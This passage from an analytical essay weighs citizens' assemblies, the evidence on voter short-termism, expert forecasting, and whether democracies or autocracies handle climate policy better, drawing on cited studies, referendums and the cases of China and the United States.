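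As a reform for the more distant future, John and MacAskill suggest an upper house devoted entirely to future generations, with members probably chosen by lot. Both houses would have to approve every law, so the upper house, like Brennan's epistocratic council, could block laws but not pass them alone.

Members of the upper house would have a personal stake in the future, because the size of their pensions would depend on results decades later. In one version, sitting members would judge their predecessors, knowing that their own successors would judge them. This could extend their concern well beyond their own lifetimes. But members would be trying to please their successors, and if successive houses shared a mistaken idea of what helps future people, each would reward the previous one for acting on it.

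### Who runs the assembly

Somebody has to decide which experts an assembly hears and which questions it may discuss. In France, a 15-member governance committee made these decisions in closed meetings. Seven of its members came from the state advisory council that hosted the convention. Macron had talked of replacing that council with a new chamber. The convention's final report recommended giving the council a larger role, although this had no obvious connection with cutting emissions.

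Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, judged that the organisers had significant influence but left members free to choose. The members' rejection of a carbon tax supports that judgement, though Landemore, one of the researchers, is also a leading advocate of assemblies. In an interview with Chwalisz, also titled *Politics Without Politicians*, she accepts that organisers have too much control. She describes a new assembly on property taxes in Connecticut, designed to let members choose their own experts and timetable. A proposed global assembly on AI would also need a way to limit organisers' control.

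Ethan Porter doubts that a lottery can get rid of political leaders. He points to a French assembly member whom Landemore calls Omar. Omar, a surgeon, shouted at experts, and the other members came to like and respect him. If people like Omar emerge in every assembly, shy members may end up following someone they never elected.

### People who are not chosen

Choosing people by lottery gives everyone the same chance of power, but only a few end up with it. Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, compares the idea that this empowers everyone to the claim that a lottery makes everyone who buys a ticket richer. Guerrero replies that people would have about a 12 per cent chance of serving in their lifetime, which he thinks is worth more than a tiny chance of deciding an election. But if 3,000 of America's 270 million adults joined the national legislatures each year, a person's chance over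 60 years would be about 1 in 1,500. Nearly all of the 12 per cent must come from state and local bodies, and Nwanevu objects that a say over a bike lane doesn't make up for having none over a war.

Different panels could also reach different answers. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would support a measure after studying it. A random panel of 36 would vote against it about 22 per cent of the time, a panel of 108 about 13 per cent, and one of Guerrero's legislatures of 450 less than 2 per cent. This matters because only a third of the British assembly voted on some proposals. Larger panels reduce the problem but make it harder for everyone to join the same discussion.

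Citizens could not vote out a lottery-chosen legislature that governed badly. Its members would leave when their terms ended, which protects against permanent rule, but citizens would have no say in who replaced them. Greene adds that mass movements would have no obvious way to turn their demands into law, and that organised opposition can improve decisions by challenging beliefs that everyone else shares. These objections are much stronger against replacing elections than against an assembly that advises an elected parliament.

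An assembly can also make a proposal and leave the decision to voters. In Ireland, an assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Members of the French assembly chose not to put most of their measures to a referendum because they feared voters would reject them. Landemore thinks they were wrong, since polls found majorities for 13 of the 14 main proposals. But polls showed Switzerland's climate law ahead before voters rejected it in 2021.

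A few randomly chosen bodies have made binding decisions. In 2021, a commission of 13 Michigan voters drew the state's electoral maps, a job that elected politicians had used to protect their own seats. Two years later, federal judges threw out 13 of the commission's state legislative districts for relying too heavily on race. Ordinary people with real power make serious mistakes too, so their decisions need a check from courts or some other body.

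### Guessing what future people want

Unlike absent foreigners, the people of 2126 can't be asked whether they agree with those who speak for them. Hungary's parliament chose an environmental lawyer to represent future generations. The researchers whom Cremer and Kemp criticise would say that future people need advanced technology above all. An economist might worry more about the public debt they would inherit. Each could sincerely claim to speak for future generations.

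John and MacAskill want the upper house and an independent research institute to agree on measurable long-term goals, and to update them as forecasts improve. This would show whether members had met their goals, but not whether they had chosen the right ones. Almost anyone would want to avoid a flooded city or a permanent dictatorship, so preventing such dangers requires much less guessing about what future people would want than deciding how much wilderness they would trade for higher incomes.

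## How well voters and experts judge long-run questions

Plans to give future people a spokesman and plans to take power away from voters both assume that voters care too little about the future. According to one Project Syndicate commentary, voters tend to punish politicians who prevent a catastrophe and reward those who look heroic during one. Researchers have tested such claims using election results, experiments and referendums. Some have also tested experts and politicians, and found that they make many mistakes too.

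### Do voters reward prevention?

The main evidence for the charge comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009), which compares federal disaster spending with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,000 counties. Healy and Malhotra separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more money, after allowing for the national swing.

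Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from 1 dollar per person to 10, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about 27,000 dollars. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about 3 billion dollars a year on relief and less than 200 million on preparedness.

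This looks like an expensive mistake. In the data, 1 per cent more preparedness spending (6.7 million dollars) reduced damage in the next election cycle by 0.105 per cent (49.4 million dollars), so each dollar saved about 7.37 dollars. Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less today. To account for this, Healy and Malhotra reduce the saving by about a third for the first cycle and by about a third again for each later cycle. Added together, the savings come to about 15 dollars for each dollar spent.

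That figure is an average. Governments probably start with the most urgent projects, so the next dollar would save less than the average, though perhaps still far more than a dollar. The estimate also covers only property and crops, not lives saved.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but two of their results complicate that description. Voters gave no extra weight to money spent in the year before an election, so they were not simply forgetting the earlier years. They also rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals and ignored other relief spending, such as clearing debris. People may just notice a cheque more easily than a stronger levee.

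Later studies mostly fit that explanation. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) finds that prevention plans in France protected towns' budgets after disasters but did not help mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) finds that a programme in Mexico City that helped households cope with water shortages did win votes for the party that ran it. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez think it won votes because families could rely less on poor water sources, a benefit people could notice without waiting for a disaster.

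### What people say they want

Election results can't show whether voters dislike disaster prevention or never hear about it, so Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). When they had to choose, 69 per cent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent put relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

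The researchers then described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending on relief. But the researchers told respondents what the governor had done, which real voters often don't know, and respondents didn't have to pay the taxes themselves.

As a check, Gilens and colleagues looked for state referendums devoted to disaster prevention. Of the 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots, nine passed. About eight would have passed at the 75 per cent rate for all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots, so voters evidently did not dislike prevention. However, several of the measures funded it by borrowing, which leaves much of the bill to later taxpayers.

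Both studies could be right, because voters may want prevention and still fail to reward politicians for work they never hear about. Publicity could help in that case. If voters didn't care about prevention, politicians' incentives would be just as bad, but publicity would do much less.

Disasters draw attention to prevention, but often only briefly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of the city's voters called them the top concern, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain such a fall. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* reports that support for the Green Party rose across Germany after the floods of 2021 and fell back within weeks. The flood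 helped incumbents who promised money for reconstruction.

### Impatience or distrust

Someone who rejects a policy with distant benefits may be impatient, or may doubt that the benefits will ever arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, used an experiment to separate these explanations. Americans read about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to prevent much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some read that, without the reform, a crisis would come in five years, and others read that it would come in 40.

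Jacobs and Matthews report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013) that support for a reform was nearly 20 per cent higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was further off. The delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered much less when the researchers reassured people that the reform needed only simple bookkeeping. They found little sign that people objected because they cared less about the future or expected to be dead by then.

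The doubters had some reason for doubt. If each election brings a 10 per cent chance of a government that spends the money on something else, the promise has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one election but only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the ten held over 40 years. Still, the researchers couldn't assign trust at random, and distrustful people may also differ in other ways. The bookkeeping result is stronger evidence because people were assigned at random to read the reassurance.

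An experiment in rural Malawi, in a region that floods almost every year, supports the same explanation. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament, and they favoured those who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparations had succeeded, they valued preparedness about as much as successful relief. They seem to have expected preparations to fail, and Hartmann found no evidence that worries about corrupt politicians were the reason.

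Other experiments do find a preference for early benefits. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between policies that would save lives. Among those aged 55 and over, a policy was 19 percentage points less likely to be chosen if its benefits came in 50 years instead of ten. But the number of lives saved mattered more than the timing, and people of all ages showed no special preference for benefits that would arrive before they died. Some of the preference for early benefits may also reflect doubt, since respondents might reasonably have suspected that a plan to save lives in 2073 would fail. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, standard survey questions tend not to separate attitudes to delay from attitudes to risk.

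Some people change their views when they have more reason to care about the future. *Valuing the Future* (2024) followed 9,500 Americans from 2010 to 2014 and found that becoming a parent raised support for immediate action on climate change by about 4 percentage points. But only 187 of them became parents, and the survey question didn't mention what action would cost.

The right remedy depends heavily on whether voters are impatient or distrustful. In the earlier example, a policy costs 100 dollars now and returns 300 dollars in 20 years. A woman who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year values that return at 166 dollars today. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the government will deliver, the value falls to 83 dollars and she votes no. A man who fully trusts the government but discounts at 8 per cent values the return at 64 dollars and also votes no. A legal guarantee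 would win her vote if it raised the chance of delivery above about 60 per cent, but it would not change his.

If most reluctant voters resemble the woman, governments should concentrate on making their promises believable. Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the money went into a trust fund reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, oversaw the work. An independent agency might reassure voters for the same reason it reassures investors. But taking away the votes of people who distrust politicians would leave them with even less protection against broken promises. Insulating decisions from voters makes more sense if most reluctant voters resemble the man.

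### Did sharks cost a president votes?

A harsher charge is that voters punish governments for things that no government controls. In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey and ruined the season for its beach resorts. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared President Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey in 1916 with his vote there in 1912, and estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share by about three percentage points in the beach counties. Their book *Democracy for Realists* (2016) made the shark example famous. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

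If this is how people vote, elections are a poor way to correct mistakes, because voters could remove a government over bad weather and re-elect one whose policies failed.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall tested the claim in "Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?" (2018). Using data on fatal shark attacks across the United States and county election results from 1872 to 2012, they found no consistent loss for the president's party. The New Jersey result also became smaller or less certain when they analysed it in other reasonable ways. Neighbouring beach counties often swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks, so four counties that moved the same way are much weaker evidence than four independent cases.

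Achen and Bartels replied that most shark attacks do not wreck a local economy, so mixing them with those of 1916 would hide a real effect. That is a fair objection to the national comparison, but it means the shark claim depends on one summer in one state. The evidence that voters react to disasters in general is better, and they don't always react blindly. Hartmann cites two studies in which voters punished politicians less for a disaster if they provided effective relief.

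### Votes on climate and nuclear power

Referendums on climate policy test voters with real costs and real campaigns. The table gives the share of voters who said yes.

| Vote | What a yes meant | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2016 | A new carbon tax, offset mainly by a lower sales tax | 41% |
| Washington State, 2018 | A new carbon fee, spent mostly on clean energy | 43% |
| Switzerland, 2021 | Higher charges on fuel and flights, partly returned to the public | 48% |
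| Switzerland, 2023 | Net zero by 2050, with subsidies and no new taxes | 59% |
| Washington State, 2024 | Repeal of the state's existing carbon market | 38% |
| Hamburg, 2025 | Climate neutrality by 2040 instead of 2045 | 53% |

Voters rejected all three proposals for new or higher charges and approved both proposals built around a target. The Hamburg law sets yearly limits on emissions but lets later city governments choose most of the measures, so voters could approve it without knowing what they would pay. Approving a distant target is therefore weak evidence that voters are patient. The Swiss have voted similarly on other long-run questions. In 2001, 85 per cent approved a constitutional limit on government borrowing that specified no cuts, but in 2024 about 75 per cent rejected a higher retirement age.

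Personal cost only partly explains why voters reject climate policies. In November 2025, 78 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs that would have paid for climate measures. Hardly any of them would ever have owed the tax, though opponents warned that rich taxpayers would leave the country and others would have to make up the lost revenue.

In Washington State, changing how carbon revenue would be used made little difference to the vote. The 2016 tax would have cut other taxes to attract conservatives, but some environmental and left-wing groups opposed it because it did not fund clean energy. The 2018 fee did fund clean energy, and oil companies spent about $30 million to defeat it. The economists Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor estimated in "Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?" that the two campaigns reduced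 support for carbon pricing by 20 percentage points. They concluded that surveys overstate support for such taxes, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys showing support for disaster prevention too.

Yet in 2024 the same state's voters kept a carbon price that had already raised petrol prices. The state legislature had created the carbon market in 2021, and by 2024 its revenue was paying for public transport and other services that repeal would have put at risk. This fits Lockwood's view that climate laws last when they create groups with a reason to defend them. Unsure voters also tend to vote no, which worked against a new charge in 2016 and 2018 but helped protect the existing one in 2024. The law's defenders also outspent its opponents in 2024, unlike in the earlier votes. With so few referendums, nobody can say how much each difference mattered, but the results suggest that it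 is easier to keep a carbon price than to introduce one by referendum.

Swiss voters followed a similar pattern on nuclear power, rejecting a fast phase-out and then accepting a slower one. In November 2016, 54 per cent voted against closing all reactors by 2029, a plan that would have shut three of the five within about a year. Six months later, 58 per cent approved a law that banned new reactors but let the existing ones run as long as they were safe.

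Timing also seems to affect how voters judge long-run questions. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, about 94 per cent of voters in an Italian referendum rejected a return to nuclear power. Whether that was a mistake depends on how one compares the risk of accidents with the harm from the fuels Italy burned instead. Either way, a decision meant to last for decades should not depend heavily on recent news.

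### How well experts forecast

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock gave experts a comparable test. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He typically asked them how likely something, such as a country's government debt, was to rise, fall or stay about the same.

One way to measure the accuracy of such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you say 80 per cent and the event happens, you score 0.2², or 0.04; if it doesn't, you score 0.8², or 0.64. Someone who says 80 per cent every time and is right 80 per cent of the time averages 0.16. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, they average 0.28, which is worse than the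 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 per cent.

Many of Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did hardly better in their own field than experts from other fields. But the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, though the benefit of more knowledge soon levelled off.

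Later tournaments showed that some people can forecast much better. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a contest to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteers. The project gave some volunteers about an hour's training, put some in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records. The top 2 per cent, called superforecasters, mostly stayed ahead in later years, although few were professional specialists in the subjects they predicted. This is a good reason to choose advisers by their forecasting record rather than their fame or qualifications.

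However, most of the contest's questions had answers within about a year. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can help over decades, but it is hard to know in advance which questions it will help with.

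Even a good forecasting record is weak evidence of who is right about the rarest dangers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1 per cent, while specialists in the various risks put it at about 6 per cent. Months of discussion barely reduced the gap. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also do little to show which estimate was right. Someone who finds the two equally believable today should then give the lower one only about a 51 per cent chance of having been right.

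Experts have done much better on the physics of climate change than on its economics. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global warming, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for wrong assumptions about emissions and other outside influences. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 per cent a year and was never above 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by about 15 per cent a year, or about 80 per cent over the decade, compared with the 23 per cent implied by the average projection.

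This supports letting physicists determine how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. It gives much less support to letting modellers decide how much economic output to give up, because those projections greatly overestimated the cost of clean electricity.

### Politicians and officials

Elected politicians can be more prone to some errors of judgment than the people who elect them, even though they study policy for a living. In "Nonrepresentative Representatives" (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave the same decision problems to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely to keep putting money into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. They were also more likely to stick with whichever option the researchers described as the existing policy, and their choices depended more on whether a risk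 was worded as a gain or a loss.

Porter and Gibbons treat these biases as another fault of democracy, but they are at least as strong a reason not to give the same politicians more freedom from voters. The study also can't show whether politics makes people more biased or attracts people who already are.

Unelected officials have similar weaknesses. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department in "Biased Policy Professionals" (2019). The officials let sunk costs and changes in wording sway their decisions, and they misread data more often when the correct answer conflicted with their political views. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of these errors, which is encouraging for committees and citizens' assemblies.

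Politicians also misjudge what voters want. Legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Barnfield cites research showing that politicians prioritize the short term when they believe citizens want them to. Some of the short-termism that people blame on voters may therefore come from politicians misreading them. This mistake can persist because legislators who are sure nobody cares about prevention never campaign on it, and so don't learn that voters do care.

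## Whether less democratic states do better on climate

If voters were the main obstacle to climate policy, autocracies, where people cannot replace their rulers in free and fair elections, should have done better than democracies. Researchers who compared the two found that democracies tend to promise more and adopt more climate policies, but it is much less clear that they cut emissions faster. China complicates the comparison because it emits the most carbon dioxide of any country and also builds the most clean energy.

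### Promises, emissions and technology

A country can do well on one measure and badly on another. Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, scored countries from 0 to 1 on their political commitment to limiting climate change. They also recorded how fast each country's greenhouse gas emissions per person were changing. A few of their figures show how far the two can diverge:

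| Country | Commitment score | Average yearly change in emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| Japan | 0.65 | +0.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |

China was level with Japan and slightly ahead of the United States on climate commitments, but its emissions grew far faster than theirs. North Korea has the best emissions record in the table because its economy collapsed in the 1990s.

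A country's emissions can be measured in total or per unit of output. In Comerford and Dzido's economic model (*Can autocracies save climate?*, 2025), autocracies emit less in total, but only because their economies grow more slowly. The democracies in the model invest more in renewable energy and emit less per unit of output. The climate responds to total emissions, so the autocracies do better by that standard, but few people would choose slower growth as a climate policy if cleaner growth were possible.

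None of these measures credits a country for making solar panels cheap enough for its neighbours to burn less coal, and this omission matters most for China.

### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones. They also use more energy, but they can better afford to replace coal. Researchers adjust for income, but there are few rich autocracies to compare with rich democracies, and most of them depend on oil or gas revenue. Barbier (2024), in *Greenness and Democracy*, found that the link between democracy and green policy depends on income. From 1995 to 2020, rich democracies were more likely than poor ones to adopt such policies.

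Trade also distorts the figures. If Germany closes a steelworks and buys the steel from China, German emissions fall and Chinese emissions rise, although Germans use as much steel as before. *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies* (Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger, 2025) covers 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 and finds that democracies move more of their emissions abroad. Among the more democratic countries, those that moved a lot of emissions abroad emitted about 1.75 tonnes less per person at home than those that moved little. Among the less democratic countries, the difference was about 0.75 tonnes.

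But offshoring explains only a small part of the emissions cuts in some rich democracies. V-Dem's *Democracy is Good for Climate Ambitions* (2021), a briefing from a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, cites a study of 18 rich democracies whose emissions fell substantially between 2005 and 2015. Most of the fall came from using less energy and getting a smaller share of it from fossil fuels.

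The last difficulty is that few countries change their political system. Canada was a democracy throughout the period these studies cover, and China was an autocracy. The two also differ in wealth, history and industry, and no statistical adjustment can account for all these differences.

### What the cross-national studies found

Bättig and Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They estimated that moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's would raise a country's commitment score by 0.19, about the gap between Japan and Norway. The same move would improve its score for emission levels by only 0.06, and democracy had no clear effect on whether emissions were rising or falling. Neumayer's *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?* (2002) had contrasted strong evidence that democracies make more environmental commitments with weaker evidence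 that they get better results.

Transport may explain part of the gap between democracies' climate commitments and their emissions. Bättig and Bernauer found that democracies had more trouble than autocracies limiting transport emissions, and suggested that elected governments are reluctant to restrict people's mobility. The statistical evidence for this was weak, but it fits what happened to fuel charges in Canada and France. The study's data also end in 2004, before most countries had passed any serious climate law.

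Later pledges follow the same pattern. V-Dem cites a study of countries' targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which a full democracy's target was consistent with about 1.6 °C less warming than a full autocracy's. V-Dem produced its briefing for a project meant to build the case for democracy, so it emphasises favourable results.

Studies that break democracy into parts disagree about which parts help. In *The diverse impacts of democracy on greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), Yacov Tsur analysed more than 150 countries from 1990 to 2021. Direct popular votes had the strongest link with lower emissions, followed by active civil society groups and then strong protection of individual liberties. *Direct Democracy and The Environment* (2024), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, adds that democracy at first raises emissions by speeding up growth, then lowers them once a country is richer.

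The result for popular votes is surprising because voters in Switzerland and Washington State rejected higher carbon charges. Tsur attributes it to referendums weakening special interests. But few countries hold national referendums often, and Switzerland, the best-known example, gets most of its electricity from dams and nuclear plants. With so few countries, the link may have little to do with the votes themselves.

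Escher and Walter-Rogg (2023), in *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions*, cite a 2022 study by Selseng and colleagues that tested five conceptions of democracy and found that none affected climate outcomes over time. Their own analysis of 66 democracies and 69 autocracies from 1990 to 2020 found that, among the democracies, those with more social equality and more active citizens' groups had better long-run emissions trends.

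Corruption seems to matter a great deal. In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2018), Marina Povitkina found that more democratic countries emitted less carbon dioxide only where corruption was low. Where it was high, they did no better than autocracies. V-Dem cites a study that may explain this, because it found that climate laws had less effect where the rule of law was weak. A new law cut a country's emissions by 2.43 per cent within three years where the rule of law was strong, but by only 0.27 per cent, about a ninth as much, where it was weak.

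### Countries that become less democratic

Studying countries as they change avoids some of the problems of comparing Canada and China. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, studied 160 countries from 1991 to 2022. They identified periods when a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1, and estimated what would have happened without the decline.

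The researchers found no detectable effect of democratic backsliding on emissions. Backsliding countries emitted about 0.5 per cent more greenhouse gas per person than expected, with a margin of error from 0.5 per cent less to 1.5 per cent more. The number of climate policies they adopted did not change detectably either, and the results were similar for right-wing governments alone.

This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect in either direction, but weaker evidence about the long run, because power stations last for decades and emissions change slowly. The study also counted only the policies governments adopted, not the ones they weakened or repealed, so a government could have dismantled its predecessor's climate laws without affecting the count. Bernauer and Böhmelt acknowledge this but still think liberal democracies do better than autocracies on average. They add that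 virtually no liberal democracy is doing enough to reach net zero emissions by 2050.

### China's clean energy

China is the strongest case for central direction. The government has supported solar panels, batteries and electric cars for many years without having to defend the cost in an election. In 2022 the International Energy Agency found that China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels. In 2024 it installed 333 gigawatts of solar power, more than the rest of the world combined, according to Vote Earth Now's *China’s CO2 emissions have been flat or falling for past 18 months* (2025).

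China's CO2 emissions have stopped growing. They fell by about 0.3 per cent in 2025 (Myllyvirta 2026, *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*), and in the third quarter of 2026 they were 3.1 per cent lower than a year earlier (Myllyvirta 2026, *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*). Solar, wind and nuclear output grew by more than twice as much as total electricity demand. In September, 67 per cent of new passenger cars and half of new heavy trucks were electric.

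Central direction is only part of the explanation. The Iran war disrupted oil supplies and raised fuel prices, which pushed drivers towards electric vehicles, and a construction slump reduced demand for steel and cement. But drivers could switch so quickly only because the vehicles and chargers already existed. Democracies also helped make solar power cheap. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet describes how American researchers developed the technology and German subsidies created a mass market before Chinese companies expanded production and cut costs.

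### China's coal and its missing alarms

China is still building coal-fired power stations at a near-record rate. It added 30 gigawatts of coal capacity in the first half of 2026, the most since 2016, and retired less than 3 (Myllyvirta 2026, *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*). Another 204 gigawatts were under construction. China's coal plants are running for fewer and fewer hours, which hurts their profits.

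Central planning helps keep coal in use. The authorities fix the prices paid to coal plants months ahead, so the plants have little reason to cut back when the sun shines or the wind blows. Grid operators then turn away wind and solar power they could have used, and this waste raised coal use in early 2026. The government responded partly by loosening its limits on the waste. Official figures had greatly understated the waste, and Myllyvirta notes that the monthly figures had recently stopped appearing.

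In *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, Shen (2024) argues that autocracies can make climate policy faster than democracies but often find it harder to carry out. Their speed helps only if their leaders care about the climate, and China's leaders did not treat environmental protection as a serious priority until after 2012. To carry out a policy, a government needs to know whether local officials and companies are obeying it. It can send inspectors or rely on journalists, campaigners and residents to report violations. People in autocracies are more afraid to complain, so their rulers depend more on inspectors.

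China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, relies on companies to report their emissions honestly, but in 2022 the environment ministry exposed contractors who had knowingly helped to fabricate the data. Companies in democracies cheat too. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that hid their pollution during official tests, but an independent research group and an American university helped to expose it without waiting for a government order.

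Inspections can work if the government tries hard enough. In the first round of a national campaign against pollution, Chinese inspectors penalised 29,000 businesses, detained 1,527 people and disciplined more than 18,000 officials. Shen reports that such campaigns have reduced evasion for long periods, though at a high cost, and thinks they could improve carbon data too. But Shen thinks cutting emissions from steel, cement and chemicals depends more on a country's technology and level of development than on its political system.

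### Why most autocracies don't resemble China

China's success with solar panels is little evidence of how Russia, Iran or Saudi Arabia, whose governments get part of their revenue from fossil fuels, will do on climate. Researchers have paid less attention to differences among authoritarian states than to the link between democracy and climate action. *Normative Implications Examining the Case for a Democratic Versus an Authoritarian Environmental Approach* (2025), a systematic review of work published from 2000 to 2022, describes that link as thoroughly studied and interest in authoritarian states as growing.

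In a recent study, Bill Kakenmaster compared 108 countries under authoritarian rule, according to the Kellogg Institute, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame. He found that the more a regime earned from oil and gas, the less it did to limit emissions. This makes sense because a ruler can use oil money to pay the police, reward allies and keep taxes low.

Kakenmaster also found that oil money did less harm to climate policy where other institutions could restrain the ruler. An extra $1,000 of oil and gas income per person was associated with almost half a tonne more emissions per person where these constraints were weak, but about an eighth of a tonne where they were strong. A parliament that can investigate the oil ministry makes it harder for a ruler to use the industry as a private fund. The finding counts against the idea that a leader needs fewer checks to act on climate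 change, at least in countries with oil.

Escher and Walter-Rogg found that autocracies with more local and regional democracy had better long-run emissions trends, but that this benefit was smaller where the military had more influence over the government.

### America's reversals

Elections can also undo climate policy quickly. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credit for buying electric cars and set an earlier end date for the wind and solar power credits. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

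The reversal will probably have a large effect on American emissions. In 2024 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, projected that by 2035 they would be 38 to 56 per cent below their 2005 level. A year later it projected a fall of only 26 to 35 per cent. The reversal also gives clean-energy investors another reason to doubt government promises.

Most Americans probably did not want all this. Donald Trump had campaigned against the Paris Agreement and subsidies for electric cars, and won 49.8 per cent of the vote in 2024. But in a Gallup poll before the election, only 21 per cent of voters called climate change extremely important to their choice, compared with 52 per cent for the economy. In an AP-NORC poll in January 2025, about half of adults opposed leaving the Paris Agreement and only about a fifth supported it.

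Opinion had moved in Trump's direction, though. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who wanted to put renewable energy ahead of fossil fuels fell from 79 per cent in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025. Such polls also seldom mention cost, so they may overstate support for climate policy. Voters most likely chose a president mainly for other reasons and did not care enough about climate policy to stop the reversal.

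Narrow majorities in Congress made the tax credits easy to undo. The Senate passed both the 2022 law that created or extended them and the 2025 law that cut them back by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie each time. Creating groups that benefit from a climate law does not always save it. Most of the factories and other projects that the credits supported were in districts represented by Republicans, nearly all of whom voted for the cuts.

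Healthy democracies reverse climate policies too, so the decline of American democracy may not explain this reversal. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later, after an ordinary change of government. Some people would still blame democratic decline. Dialogue Earth's *Authoritarianism is supercharging the climate crisis* uses the United States as an example of a country whose leaders adopt authoritarian tactics and entrench fossil fuels. Bernauer and Böhmelt also see democratic backsliding there, alongside the dismantling of climate policy.

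Giving leaders more power would not necessarily prevent reversals. The president left the Paris Agreement and the agency withdrew its finding, both without a vote in Congress. A president with the emergency powers that some climate writers recommend could have undone even more. Autocracies also weaken their plans. In 2021 Xi Jinping promised that China would gradually reduce its coal use between 2026 and 2030. Under the latest plans, coal use will only "enter a plateau", and no opposition party could challenge the change.

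### Real autocracies and imagined ones

All these studies cover existing autocracies, whose rulers mostly gained power through parties, armies or royal families, and hardly any because they understood the climate. Neither the "eco-elites" that Shearman and Smith proposed nor Brennan's epistocracy is in the data, so a poor record among today's autocracies does not prove that either would fail.

China's solar industry does not support the case for replacing democracy, because a country that gave up free elections to deal with climate change could not be sure of getting rulers who would support solar power as China's have. Its rulers might depend on oil, or care about the climate now and lose interest later, and its people would have no peaceful way to replace them.

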